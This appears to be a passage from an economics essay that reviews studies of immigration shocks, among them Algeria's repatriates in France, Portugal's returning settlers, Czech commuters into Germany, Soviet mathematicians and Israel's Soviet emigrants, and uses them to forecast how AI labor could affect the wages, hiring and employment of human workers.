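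### France, Portugal and Turkey

Jennifer Hunt's 1992 study of the repatriates from Algeria used the regional design. Many of the repatriates settled in the south of France, more for the warm climate than for the wages. Hunt estimated that their arrival had lowered average annual pay by at most 1.3% by 1967. They made up 1.6% of the labor force, so pay fell by at most about 0.8% for each 1% they added to the labor force.

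*The Impact of Immigration on Wage Dynamics* (Anthony Edo, 2020) later followed the same regions for longer. Wages in the regions with more repatriates fell between 1962 and 1968 and had recovered by 1976. The repatriates were better educated than the average French worker, and the pay gap between more and less educated workers stayed narrower throughout. The model predicts this pattern, because investment can restore the average wage but educated workers remain less scarce than before. Miami is harder to explain, because there the dropouts' pay recovered relative to everyone else's.

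A later French study, Borjas and Edo's *Gender, Selection into Employment, and the Wage Impact of Immigration* (2021), shows that a stable average wage can hide losses. In data from 1976 onward, immigration seemed to leave women's wages unchanged while fewer women worked. The women who left work had been among the lower paid, so their departure kept the average for working women from falling. After correcting for this, Borjas and Edo found similar wage elasticities for women and men, between −0.8 and −1.0. AI could similarly raise average pay in an occupation for a while if firms first stop hiring for their lowest-paid jobs.

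Portugal had a larger shock. After the revolution of 1974 it gave up its African colonies, and about 600,000 settlers returned, adding roughly 10% to the labor force in three years. In *The Impact of 1970s Repatriates from Africa on the Portuguese Labor Market* (1996), Carrington and de Lima compared Portugal with Spain and France and found no clear loss that they could separate from the slump then affecting all of Europe. But their comparisons between Portuguese districts suggested that wages did considerably worse where more settlers returned. The revolution also brought a minimum wage and widespread nationalization, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the settlers. Portugal is close to the ideal case for forecasting the effects of AI, because a large inflow reached a whole country within a few years, but its results are the least certain.

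In Turkey, the inflow of Syrian refugees affected jobs more than wages. By 2017 the country had taken in more than three million refugees, about 4% of its population, and until 2016 nearly all of them had to work without permits. *The Impact of Syrian Refugees on Natives' Labor Market Outcomes in Turkey* (Ceritoğlu et al., 2017) compared regions near the border with similar regions farther away in the first two years of the inflow. It found a negligible effect on Turkish workers' wages, but a little over 2% of the working-age population lost informal jobs. Formal employment rose slightly.

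### The American surge of 2021 to 2024

The most recent evidence comes from the United States. Net unauthorized immigration rose from an average of 0.1 million people a year between 2000 and 2019 to about 1.75 million a year between 2021 and 2024. According to *The Postpandemic US Immigration Surge*, most of the newcomers were low-skilled relative to the existing workforce. Three studies from 2026 estimate the effect on wages, and they disagree about whether it was positive or negative.

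Wilson and Zhou used immigration court records to count arrivals and departures in each commuting zone, a group of counties that forms a local labor market. They used only the part of each area's inflow that they could predict from where earlier migrants had settled and how many people were arriving elsewhere in the country, because migrants may head for places with plenty of jobs. When unauthorized immigrant workers equal to 1% of local employment arrived, local employment rose by 0.96%. The estimated effect on average weekly wages was about −1%, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

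This finding is weaker than "no effect on wages". A 1% fall in the average wage for each 1% inflow of newcomers would be at the bottom of Dustmann and Schönberg's range. Part of that fall would occur even if nobody's pay changed, because the average includes the newcomers, who earn less than other workers. If they earn about 73% as much, a 1% inflow lowers the average by nearly 0.3%.

Hunt, this time with Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny, separated the two groups. Brookings' *How the migration surge reshaped local economies* summarizes their paper as finding that average wages fell in the metropolitan areas where migrants settled, while the wages of US-born workers rose. Brown (2026) gives the figures in *The economic legacy of the Biden immigration surge*. About 6.5 million migrants, at least 2% of the US population, entered outside the usual legal pathways. They raised the wages of US-born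 workers by an estimated 0.9% over the period and left their employment rate unchanged. Each migrant added about 0.4 jobs, which fits reasonably well with Wilson and Zhou's one job per migrant worker, since many migrants were children or did not work.

The largest estimates come from Clemens, Nice and Rigol (2026), in *Economic and Magnet Effects of Work Authorization for Asylum Seekers*. They also used court records and predicted inflows, but counted only working-age asylum seekers, about 760,000 people between 2021 and 2023.

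| Study | Size of inflow | Whose wages | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Zhou | Workers equal to 1% of local employment | All workers | About −1%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Hunt, Orrenius and Zavodny | The whole surge, at least 2% of the population | US-born | +0.9% |
| Clemens and colleagues | Asylum seekers equal to 1% of local population | US-born | +3.1% |
| Clemens and colleagues | Asylum seekers equal to 1% of local population | Everyone who arrived by 2020, and all citizens | +6.3% |

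The average inflow of asylum seekers was only 0.25% of the population. At Clemens and colleagues' rate, that would raise the wages of US-born workers by about 0.8%, nearly the whole gain that Hunt, Orrenius and Zavodny attribute to a group more than eight times as large. One likely reason is that asylum seekers settled in the same places as other migrants from the same countries. If an area with many asylum seekers also had many other newcomers, counting only the asylum seekers means attributing the effect of both groups to them.

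The pattern across groups is also suspicious, because earlier immigrants are usually the closest substitutes for new ones and should gain least. Clemens and colleagues report wage gains of 4.1% for citizens and 6.3% for all incumbents, a group that also includes noncitizens who came before the surge. They take this as a sign that newcomers complement existing workers. But if those noncitizens made up a tenth of incumbents, their wages would have had to rise by roughly 25% for each 1% of asylum seekers to lift the average that much. It seems more likely that places with many immigrants were recovering quickly from the pandemic for other reasons. The job gains were concentrated in restaurants, hotels and similar services, which had shut down in 2020 and were short of staff in 2021.

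Clemens and colleagues attribute the size of their estimates partly to the tight labor market of those years, and Zavodny told reporters that it was a very good time to absorb so many workers. The employment results hold up when the researchers control for earlier local trends, but those controls cannot remove the effect of a rebound that began in 2021. Their estimate for US-born workers is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 6.5%. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size, and even the direction may depend on there having been more vacancies than applicants.

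Migrants also spend money, which the standard model leaves out. *The Postpandemic US Immigration Surge* describes the newcomers as more likely than others to spend whatever they earn. Their spending supports local jobs and wages but also raises rents. Wilson and Zhou found that an inflow of workers equal to 1% of employment raised local rents by 1.4% and house prices by 2.2%, with no significant increase in building permits. Brown reports that Hunt, Orrenius and Zavodny estimate the whole surge raised rents by 1.4 to 1.6%.

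The two studies' estimates of the effect on rents differ more than they appear to. Wilson and Zhou attribute about 30% of local job growth over three years to the inflow. US payrolls grew by nearly 10% in that time, which implies an inflow of around 3% of employment and a rise in rents of about 4%. A tenant who spends a third of their income on rent would lose roughly 1.4% of their purchasing power on this estimate and 0.5% on the other study's. With a wage gain of 0.9%, the average US-born tenant would be worse off on the first estimate and better off on the second.

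An AI workforce doesn't rent apartments or eat in restaurants, so a forecaster should leave out the rise in rents and the way newcomers' spending supports local wages. The positive American estimates are therefore a poor guide to AI, even if they are right. Businesses that own or use AI will spend their extra income, but not necessarily in the places where people lose wages.

The surge has since reversed, giving economists a second test. The San Francisco Fed's *Unauthorized Immigration Effects on Local Labor Markets* (2026) found that the slowdown in net immigration reduced local employment, most of all in construction and manufacturing. Wilson and Zhou's longer paper, published a month later, estimates an effect about the same size as during the boom, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither paper has yet shown whether the departure of workers raises wages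 by as much as their arrival may have lowered them.

### Using the estimates in a forecast

A forecaster could defend any change in average wages from zero to about −1% for each 1% of added labor in the first few years. In the CGD post, Clemens describes the consensus among economists as a small effect even on natives without a high school degree. Values near zero are therefore a better starting point than values near −1%, but the French and Portuguese evidence is a reason to keep values near −1% in the range.

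In the growth path from the previous section, AI labor rises from 0.5% to 13.5% of the world's knowledge workers in three years, a somewhat faster increase than Portugal's. If its effect on wages fell within the range found for human newcomers, knowledge workers' average pay in the third year would be between 0 and about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Translators, junior programmers or customer service staff could lose much more than that average, because an inflow that is small for the whole economy may be large for their occupation. The inflow to Miami increased the number of workers by 8% overall, but by 18% among high school dropouts. The monthly survey and the simple model both suggest that the dropouts' wages fell by around 10%, though there is a real possibility that they didn't fall at all. A forecast for one occupation should start from the amount of AI work in that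 occupation and how easily its employers could use other workers instead.

The timing of wage recovery is harder to apply to AI. Wages recovered within about 14 years in the French regions and within ten for Miami's dropouts, but in both cases the large inflow had ended long before, so investors and workers were adjusting to a shock of known size. If AI labor triples every year, they will still be adjusting to one year's inflow when a larger one arrives, and the short-run estimates may apply for much longer than they did in Miami.

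The estimates are also a poor guide to the effects of very large shocks. Suppose a study finds that a 1% inflow lowers a group's wage by 1%. A forecaster could extend this in a straight line, or assume that each further 1% increase in labor lowers the current wage by 1%. For a 10% inflow, the two rules give losses of 10% and about 9%, a difference too small for any survey to detect. For an inflow that doubles the labor supply in an occupation, the straight line gives a wage of zero and the other rule gives half the original wage. Portugal's inflow of about 10% of the workforce and the 18% rise in the number of dropouts in Miami are both too small to show which rule is more accurate.

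## Who loses work when newcomers arrive

In January 1991, Germany began letting Czechs take jobs in districts along the Czech border. They could not live there and had to either go home every day or work at most two days a week. Newspapers first reported the plan in September 1990, so residents and employers had little time to prepare. By June 1992, Czechs made up about 3% of employment in the border region and about 10% in the municipalities closest to the border.

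*Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler, 2016) uses social security records to compare 291 municipalities near the border with 1,259 similar ones inland. Because Czechs may have preferred towns with plenty of jobs, the paper uses only the part of each town's inflow predicted by its distance from the nearest border crossing. It finds that each percentage point of Czech workers lowered native employment by 0.93% over three years and native wages by 0.13%. Without the correction, the estimated fall in native employment is only 0.26%.

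If 100 commuters arrive in a town with 1,000 native workers, an inflow of 10%, then three years later about 93 fewer natives work there, total employment is up by only 7, and native wages are 1.3% lower than they would otherwise have been. Real wages were growing by about 3% a year for people who kept their jobs, so they lost less than half a year's growth. The estimate of 93 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 43 to 142.

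### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Native employment in a town can fall a lot without anyone losing a job. Before the commuters came, about 18% of workers in a typical border municipality had not worked there a year earlier, and about 16% left each year. A town of 1,000 workers would take on about 540 people in three years. Its employers could make room for the commuters just by hiring about a sixth fewer natives.

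Dustmann and colleagues attribute 89% of the fall in native employment to natives who did not start work in the town. Hiring fell immediately, while departures began to rise only about a year later.

*The Effects of Immigration on Places and People* (Dustmann, Otten and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same commuters, followed the people who had jobs in these towns in 1990. The table applies the paper's estimates to the town of 1,000 native workers and 100 commuters.

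| Effect on native employment in the town | By 1993 | By 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer natives start work there | −77 | −70 |
| More of the original workers are out of work | −14 | −3 |
| Fewer of the original workers leave for jobs in other towns | +4 | 0 |
| Total | −87 | −73 |

The total describes the place as a whole, not what happened to the people who already had jobs there. The inflow raised their risk of being out of work three years later by 1.4 percentage points, and the effect had almost disappeared after five years. Reading the total as "87 people lost their jobs" overstates job losses about sixfold.

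Counting only the 14 would be just as misleading, because the 77 who never started work there may also have lost something. About 28 of them would have come from jobs in other municipalities, and most presumably kept those jobs. The other 49 would have come from outside employment. Nobody can identify them in the records, because they would have taken a job only if the commuters had not come. Some were probably school leavers who began apprenticeships instead. The number of native apprentices rose by about 13% for a 10% inflow.

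The 2016 paper estimates that direct moves from a job in one municipality to a job in another account for 17% of the fall in employment. Adding people who found work elsewhere after a spell without a job raises the share to 29%. Most of this effect came from fewer people moving or commuting into the border towns, and few people left the towns to find work. Skilled workers accounted for nearly all of the change in movement, while the fall in unskilled employment was almost entirely due to people being out of work.

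### When averages hide what happens to people

The effect on wages also differs between places and people. In the 2026 paper, a 10% inflow left the average native wage in a town almost unchanged after three years, but people who kept working there earned 1.9% less than they otherwise would have. The average barely changed because most of the natives who no longer came to work in these towns would have had low-paid jobs. Borjas and Edo found a similar effect among French women.

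Using the average wage also implies that natives respond absurdly strongly to pay. If native employment fell by 0.87% while the wage fell by only 0.008%, natives would have to cut their labor supply by 109% for every 1% fall in pay. Using the wages of people who stayed gives a more believable 4.6%.

The mix of jobs can mislead too. The share of natives in jobs that require problem-solving rose in the border towns because fewer natives entered routine jobs. Economists have often read such a rise as a sign that natives move up to better work when immigrants arrive, but Dustmann and colleagues found no increase in the number of people switching from routine jobs to more complex ones. If AI takes over routine office work, the remaining staff could similarly look more skilled on average without anyone having gained new skills.

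Regional figures are a weak guide to individual careers even in ordinary times. Across German districts from 1985 to 2015, the correlation between employment growth and the share of existing workers who kept their jobs was only 0.35. RFBerlin's *Immigration, Jobs and Wages*, a summary of the 2026 paper, applies the same caution to studies of trade and automation.

### The old, the young and the unemployed

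Young natives lost the most pay and older natives lost the most jobs. The standard model instead predicts the largest losses for natives aged 30 to 49, because most of the Czech commuters were that age. The table gives the 2016 paper's estimates for a 10% inflow. The right-hand columns adjust for each municipality's trend before the commuters came.

| Natives' age | Wages | Employment | Wages, adjusted for earlier trends | Employment, adjusted for earlier trends |
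|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −3.2% | −8.3% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| 30 to 49 | −1.0% | −5.3% | −1.5% | −9.6% |
| 50 and over | −0.7% | −19.5% | −1.7% | −14.3% |

Dustmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Older Germans could more easily stop working because many qualified for generous unemployment benefits or early retirement. Young people had less to fall back on and may have accepted lower pay to avoid a bad start to their careers. Employers could also hold down young workers' pay by giving smaller raises. Older workers' pay had stopped growing, so they would have had to take a visible cut.

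Workers over 50 were a large exception to the finding that people with jobs were safe. Dustmann told the German science news service idw, in *Do Immigrants Take Natives' Jobs?* (2025), that immigration has "only a small impact on workers who already have jobs," which is true on average. But in the 2026 paper, a 10% inflow made workers over 50 about 11 percentage points more likely to be out of work three years later, and the effect was just as large after five years. This group made up about 16% of the workforce, enough to account for all the job losses among existing workers.

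People who were out of work when the commuters arrived also did badly. For those who had last worked in the area, a 10% inflow lowered the chance of having a job three years later by 4 percentage points. Those who found work earned about 7% less than they otherwise would have, compared with 1.9% less for people who had kept their jobs. Some of the difference may come from skills fading during longer spells without work.

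### Why employment fell more than pay

If wages cannot fall, a firm has no reason to employ more people just because more are available. Each newcomer it hires takes a job that a native would have held, so a 10% inflow lowers native employment by about 10%. This is close to what happened in the border towns. Economists call wages that are slow to fall "rigid". The causes include union agreements, long-term contracts and employers' reluctance to cut the pay of people they want to keep. Where rules make dismissal expensive, firms adjust by hiring fewer natives rather than dismissing those they already employ.

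But flexible wages could produce nearly the same result. These towns were small, and natives who disliked the pay could often work somewhere else, so even a small fall in pay may have put many of them off. Dustmann and colleagues use a formula that shows how the two are connected. The change in the wage for each 1% inflow is

φc / (1 − φη)

where φ is the inverse labor demand elasticity, η is the percentage by which natives cut their labor supply when the wage falls by 1%, and c is the amount of work a newcomer does relative to a native. They estimate φ at −1.95, η at 3.7 (giving more weight to better-paid workers) and c at 0.79, which gives a wage loss of 0.19%.

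AI will be available everywhere, so people cannot avoid it by working in the next town. For AI labor measured in human-equivalent workers, c is 1. If η is only 0.5 for a whole country, the two explanations lead to very different forecasts.

| For each 1% of added labor | Pay | Employment of existing workers |
|---|---|---|
| German border towns, estimated | −0.2% | −0.9% |
| Whole country, flexible wages | −1.0% | −0.5% |
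| Whole country, wages that cannot fall | 0 | −1.0% |

The results in the middle row depend heavily on φ, which is far larger here than the simple model allows. With the simple model's value of −1/3, pay would fall by about 0.3% and employment by 0.1%.

Some evidence supports the idea that wages are rigid. The 2016 paper cites research by Joshua Angrist and Adriana Kugler, who found that immigration reduced employment more in European countries with more rigid labor market institutions. It also cites research on recessions, when pay in existing jobs changes little and employment falls mostly because firms hire less. Much of the recession research uses American data, so strict German firing rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The large pay losses of people hired from outside employment are also consistent with rigid wages, since an employer can offer a new hire less without cutting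 current employees' pay.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Rigidity matters most in the first few years, because contracts later expire and inflation can erode pay that employers never cut. The effects of a nationwide AI inflow would therefore likely start near the bottom row of the table and move toward the middle one.

### How close the case is to AI

Like AI systems, and unlike most migrants, the commuters worked in the local economy but spent very little there. They also earned about 26% less than natives of the same age, sex and education, and 13% less than natives hired in the same year for the same occupation at the same firm.

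Firms may also have been reluctant to buy equipment for a larger workforce because they thought the inflow was temporary. If so, they were partly right. Local newspapers portrayed the commuters as bad for native workers, and officials later applied the rules more strictly after complaints that conditions had worsened. The Czech share of employment declined from 1994. An employer who expects a better AI model within months may likewise put off reorganizing around the current one. The companies building data centers clearly expect AI to last, but their investment adds to the supply of AI labor rather than giving human workers more equipment.

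The main paper stops at 1993 because the number of commuters afterwards depended partly on how native workers were doing. This may help explain why *The Impact of Czech Commuters* (Moritz 2011) reached a very different conclusion, that German employees seemed to benefit in the early years, when permits were easy to get, and to suffer once the rules became stricter. But German reunification was raising the demand for labor in the early years, and the restrictions were partly a response to complaints about the local job market. German employees could therefore have done better under the looser rules even if the commuters did some harm throughout.

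The Czech commuters differ from AI in several ways. About 95% of them did routine or manual work, whereas current AI mostly does work at a computer. Employers hired each commuter to fill a whole job, but they can give AI a few tasks from each of ten jobs and keep all ten workers. The number of Czechs living within driving distance also limited the supply of commuters, whereas AI labor can be copied.

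### A prediction for AI

The border towns suggest that where employers use AI to replace human work, hiring will fall first, and layoffs will come later or stay small. Pay should fall only slightly at first for people who keep their jobs. In Germany, the pay of workers who kept their jobs responded within the first year, so the reason to expect larger pay losses later is the theory of rigid wages, not the timing in the data.

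In the growth path used earlier, AI adds 13 percentage points of labor to knowledge work in three years. If the effects were proportional to those in the 2026 paper, human employment in that work would be about 11% lower than otherwise. People who had jobs at the start would be about 2 percentage points more likely to be out of work, and those who stayed would earn about 2.4% less. If turnover were similar to that in the border towns, hiring would be about a fifth lower over the three years. Most of the AI labor arrives in the third year, when hiring could drop by nearly 40%.

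If AI replaced more of an occupation's workers in a year than normally leave, employers would have to dismiss people even if they stopped hiring. In the border towns, about 16% of workers left each year, but some took similar jobs elsewhere, which does not shrink an occupation nationally. Large layoffs would therefore become hard to avoid once AI replaced somewhat more than a tenth of an occupation's workers in a year.

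Entry-level workers are the most obvious group to watch because they have no existing job to keep. But the German evidence covers people seeking work at every age, and natives under 30 lost fewer jobs than those over 50. If firms are cutting hiring mainly to avoid layoffs, they should also hire fewer experienced applicants. If they cut only junior hiring, a likelier reason is that AI is better at junior tasks.

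If the prediction is right, hiring should fall more in occupations where employers use AI heavily than in others at the same time, and fewer hires should account for most of the lost employment. A fall in hiring alone would not confirm it, since recessions also reduce hiring. Payroll records that follow individual workers can test the prediction. If layoffs made up more than half of the loss even though normal turnover could have absorbed it, the border towns would be the wrong model for AI.

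## When the newcomers are highly skilled

Most of the newcomers in Miami and the German border towns did manual or routine work, while current AI mostly does desk work, some of which takes people years of study to learn. A few inflows of highly educated people are closer to AI. Some of these inflows harmed the experts already in the field and others seem to have helped them, so a forecaster needs to know why the effects differed.

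### Soviet mathematicians

Until about 1990, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. They needed permission to publish abroad, and the authorities opened their letters. Soviet and American mathematics developed in different directions as a result. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, just over 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 of those settled in the United States.

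*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares Americans who worked in the newcomers' fields with Americans who did not. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 63 fields, which allowed Borjas and Doran to measure how far each American's earlier work overlapped with Soviet work. One of their three measures is

D = 1 − ½ Σ |a_j − s_j|

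where a_j is the share of the American's papers in field j and s_j is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. Suppose there were only three fields, with Soviet papers split 50-30-20 among them and an American's papers split 20-30-50. D would be 0.7, because 70% of the American's work matches the Soviet mix.

Borjas and Doran then projected how much each group would have published after 1991, based on how its members' output had changed with experience before then. The table shows papers per year from 1992 to 1999.

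| Group | Projected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Quarter with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| All existing American mathematicians | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| The same Americans plus the émigrés | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The projection was badly wrong even for the people least affected by the Soviets, so part of the 21% shortfall may have other causes, such as a general shift away from Soviet-style fields. In a separate test, Borjas and Doran accounted for each field's good and bad years, and the exposed Americans' losses stayed about the same size. The émigrés therefore remain the best explanation for a loss, though 21% may overstate it.

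The paper also says, misleadingly, that the average American's output fell by about a third. That figure compares someone whose fields correlated perfectly with the Soviets' to someone whose fields did not correlate at all. The average American thesis adviser had a correlation of only 0.09.

Younger mathematicians suffered most. After 1992, perfect overlap roughly tripled the yearly chance that those with less than ten years' experience would stop publishing, compared with no overlap. The effect on more experienced mathematicians was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mathematicians who had first published after 1980 were also 10 percentage points more likely to change universities if their university later hired an émigré, while their older colleagues were no more likely to move. Those who left such universities went to places that published about 91% fewer papers. This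 gap is less alarming than it looks, because elite departments hired many of the émigrés and most moves from an elite department are downward.

### Why so few newcomers mattered so much

The émigrés amounted to about 1% of active American mathematicians, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

The émigrés were also competing for a nearly fixed number of jobs, so a post that went to one of them was usually lost to someone else. Departments that grant doctorates had 6,008 full-time mathematics posts in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and at the 82 highest-ranked institutions the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. If all the émigrés had taken posts in doctoral departments, they would have filled more than 5% of the posts there. Universities could not easily create extra posts. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department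 asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

Journal pages and readers' attention are limited too. Borjas and Doran compared 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published in more international journals. These two factors account for about 80% of the variation among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, although ten countries are too few to be conclusive. Competition for pages is a closer parallel to AI than competition for professorships, since universities do not appoint AI systems as professors. Papers written with AI can compete for the same pages, much as papers by Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home did.

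The Soviets also brought much new knowledge. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping with a problem that had stumped Diaconis for 20 years. Yet even highly exposed Americans who wrote papers with émigrés did not produce more highly cited work than before. They only avoided the decline that others suffered, which may have been because they were stronger mathematicians to begin with. New knowledge was not enough to make the existing experts better off when the room for their work did not grow.

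### German Jewish chemists

The count of American papers above leaves out anyone who started publishing after 1989. If the Soviets attracted new people to their fields, the count would miss the benefit. An earlier inflow of scientists suggests this could matter a lot.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Ninety-three chemists, about 17% of the chemistry faculty at German and Austrian universities, lost their posts over the next eight years, and 26 of them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own. They compared 60 technology classes in which these émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists held them.

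| American patents per class per year | Before 1933 | From 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| Classes with patents only by other German chemists | 218 | 249 |

Annual patents per class rose by 138 in the émigré classes and by 30 in the others. After controlling for the age of each technology and other differences, Moser and colleagues attribute 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés, an increase of 31%.

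Chemists may have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also identified the émigré classes from the dismissed chemists' patents from before 1933, when the chemists could not have been planning for American conditions. This raised the estimate to 71%.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes adds up to roughly 170,000 by 1970, though this counts patents that belong to several classes more than once. Only 13 of the émigré professors held American patents, 157 in total. Each of those patents would have had to lead to about 1,000 others, which seems implausible. The professors were part of a larger migration that included at least 34 younger chemists, so the estimate probably captures the effect of many more people. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to follow its own earlier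 trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Almost none of the gain came from chemists already in the field. American inventors who had specialized in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent. The number of people entering those fields rose by 35%, and about three-quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared patents with an émigré together had 8 patents in these classes before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

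The mathematicians and the chemists are therefore more alike than the headline results suggest, since the existing specialists did not gain in either case. The cases differed in what happened to people starting out in the profession. A chemical company can open another laboratory if it expects the products to sell, and the patent office does not limit the number of patents. Young mathematicians, however, were looking for work in a profession with almost no additional posts, and about 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991.

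### Soviet emigrants in Israel

Most economies employ few research scientists, so Israel is a better test of what happens when skilled people arrive in every profession at once. Immigration raised the country's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994 (Friedberg, 2001, *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*). More than 40% of the Soviet immigrants were college graduates, compared with about 22% of Israelis (Cohen-Goldner and Paserman, 2004, *The Dynamic Impact of Immigration on Natives’ Labor Market Outcomes*).

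Few of the Soviet immigrants to Israel could use their education at first. Their most common occupations had been engineer, manager, physician and teacher, but in Israel they were service worker, welder and housemaid. For every 100 additional immigrants who had worked in an occupation in the Soviet Union, only about 28 more worked in it in Israel. By 1994 the immigrants earned 45% less per hour than Israelis, although they had a year more schooling on average.

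This makes the effect on wages hard to measure. In a 1997 working paper, Friedberg found that Israelis' pay grew more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants, by 3 to 4% for an inflow of 10%. But the immigrants had mostly ended up in occupations where pay was already low and growing slowly. Friedberg therefore used the jobs they had held in the Soviet Union to predict which occupations they would enter in Israel, since Israeli engineers' pay could not have influenced someone's decision to train as an engineer in Leningrad. With this method, the estimate became a gain of 7% for a 10% inflow, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1% to a gain of 15%.

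A gain that large is unlikely, though Friedberg mentions anecdotal evidence that immigrants in medicine and high-tech firms filled entry-level jobs and pushed Israelis up into supervisory ones. Like other comparisons between groups of workers, Friedberg's would miss a fall in everyone's wages. Average real wages in Israel did fall for three years after 1989, but the Gulf War and the Palestinian uprising happened in the same period.

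Cohen-Goldner and Paserman separated recent immigrants from those who had been in Israel longer. A 10% increase in the share of immigrants lowered Israelis' wages by 1 to 3% in the short run, and the effect was gone after four to seven years. If language and unfamiliar work practices had kept newcomers from competing with Israelis, wages should instead have fallen little at first and more later, as the immigrants returned to their professions. Cohen-Goldner and Paserman found no effect on the overall employment rate. *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, by the same economists, does find that Israelis were more likely to stop working where there were more immigrants, but for men much of that link reflects which jobs the immigrants took.

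One reason for the recovery may be that the immigrants' skills became useful only gradually. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, found that the longer immigrants had been in Israel, the more employers paid for the skills they had brought with them. When Eckstein and Weiss weighted workers by productivity, capital per unit of labor hardly changed. A physician who cleans houses for three years adds much less to the effective labor supply than a practicing physician, which gives investors time to add capital.

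### Skilled visas and Swiss commuters

Studies of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled temporary workers, seem to contradict each other. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, compared cities that depended on the program to different degrees as Congress changed the national limit on visas. Raising the limit increased patenting by inventors with Indian and Chinese names in the cities that depended most on the program, and had no significant effect on patenting by other inventors. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, compared companies that won and lost government lotteries for the visas. The winners' total employment rose moderately at most, so the visa holders largely took the place of other workers at the same company. The winners did not patent significantly more, and there was some evidence that they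 paid lower average wages and made higher profits.

The lottery is the cleaner experiment because it picked winners at random, but it shows only what a visa is worth to one firm. A company that loses can hire someone else, and the worker it wanted may find another American employer. The lottery comparison also misses any benefit to suppliers, competitors or start-ups nearby. City comparisons include those benefits, but researchers using them can mistake a technology boom for an effect of the visas. Studies that compare firms that use AI with firms that don't will have the same limitation as the lottery. If an AI-using firm takes customers from a rival, the comparison counts the rival's loss as part of the first firm's gain.

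The clearest gains for skilled incumbents come from Switzerland, which gave workers living across the border free access to its labor market in the early 2000s. *The Abolition of Immigration Restrictions and the Performance of Firms and Workers* (Beerli, Ruffner, Siegenthaler and Peri, 2021) compared areas near the border with areas farther away. Many of the new commuters were highly educated, yet the wages of highly educated Swiss workers rose. Firms that relied on skilled staff expanded, new firms moved in, and some Swiss workers became managers. The effects came mainly from firms that had reported a shortage of skilled workers before the reform.

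This is almost the opposite of what happened in the German border towns. Swiss firms had work waiting for people who could do it, and they expected the access to last.

### Fixed slots and growing demand

Across these cases, room for the work to grow is a better predictor of whether native workers gained or lost than the new knowledge newcomers brought. The Soviet mathematicians brought many new ideas, but the American mathematicians exposed to their arrival still ended up worse off. The Swiss commuters brought skills that local firms already used but were short of, and skilled natives gained. New knowledge seems to matter more for a field's long-run size, because it can attract people who would not otherwise have entered, as it did in chemistry.

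AI probably brings both skills that workers already have and skills they lack. Developers train models largely on what people have already written, so a tax accountant will mostly see more of what tax accountants already supply. A biologist who cannot program gets a skill the laboratory lacked. The accountant is in the weaker position unless clients want much more tax advice when it gets cheaper.

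The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of work. The right-hand column is a prediction, not a finding.

| Work | What limits the amount | Likely effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| University research | Posts, grants, journal pages | Holders of permanent posts keep them; young researchers find it harder to publish and get hired |
| Tax returns and company audits | The number of taxpayers and companies | Fewer people needed |
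| Lawsuits | Judges' time | More filings and longer queues, with few extra jobs |
| Industrial research | Budgets and laboratory capacity | New people enter; existing specialists gain little |
| Software | What customers will pay for | Much more software; jobs grow only in the parts AI does badly |

Software is the most hopeful case. Companies want many programs they cannot afford, so lower costs should lead to a lot more software. It is also the easiest case to misread, because more software may not mean more jobs for programmers. In Switzerland, expanding firms still needed Swiss managers and specialists because the number of commuters was limited, but a software company can give the extra work to AI as well. The number of human programmers would hold steady only if demand for software grew at least as fast as the amount of work AI takes over.

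Fixed slots can also protect people from AI, however good it is, if the law or an employer's rules reserve those slots for humans. The Soviet mathematicians displaced young Americans so directly because they could take university posts. In universities, AI is more likely to make it harder for applicants to stand out than to reduce the number of professors, unless administrators decide they need fewer people to produce the same research.

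### Language, licenses and local knowledge

The delay in Israel came largely from barriers that AI does not face in the same form. Immigrants had to learn Hebrew before they could teach or manage, while leading AI models already work in most major languages.

Professional licenses are a stronger barrier. An AI system can draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis, but in most places a licensed person has to take responsibility for it. This limits AI to junior work, like the immigrant doctors and engineers who filled the junior jobs. License holders may gain because they can supervise more work, while trainees lose the tasks they used to learn from. In occupations without licenses, such as programming, translation and marketing, employers can give AI skilled work as soon as they trust the results.

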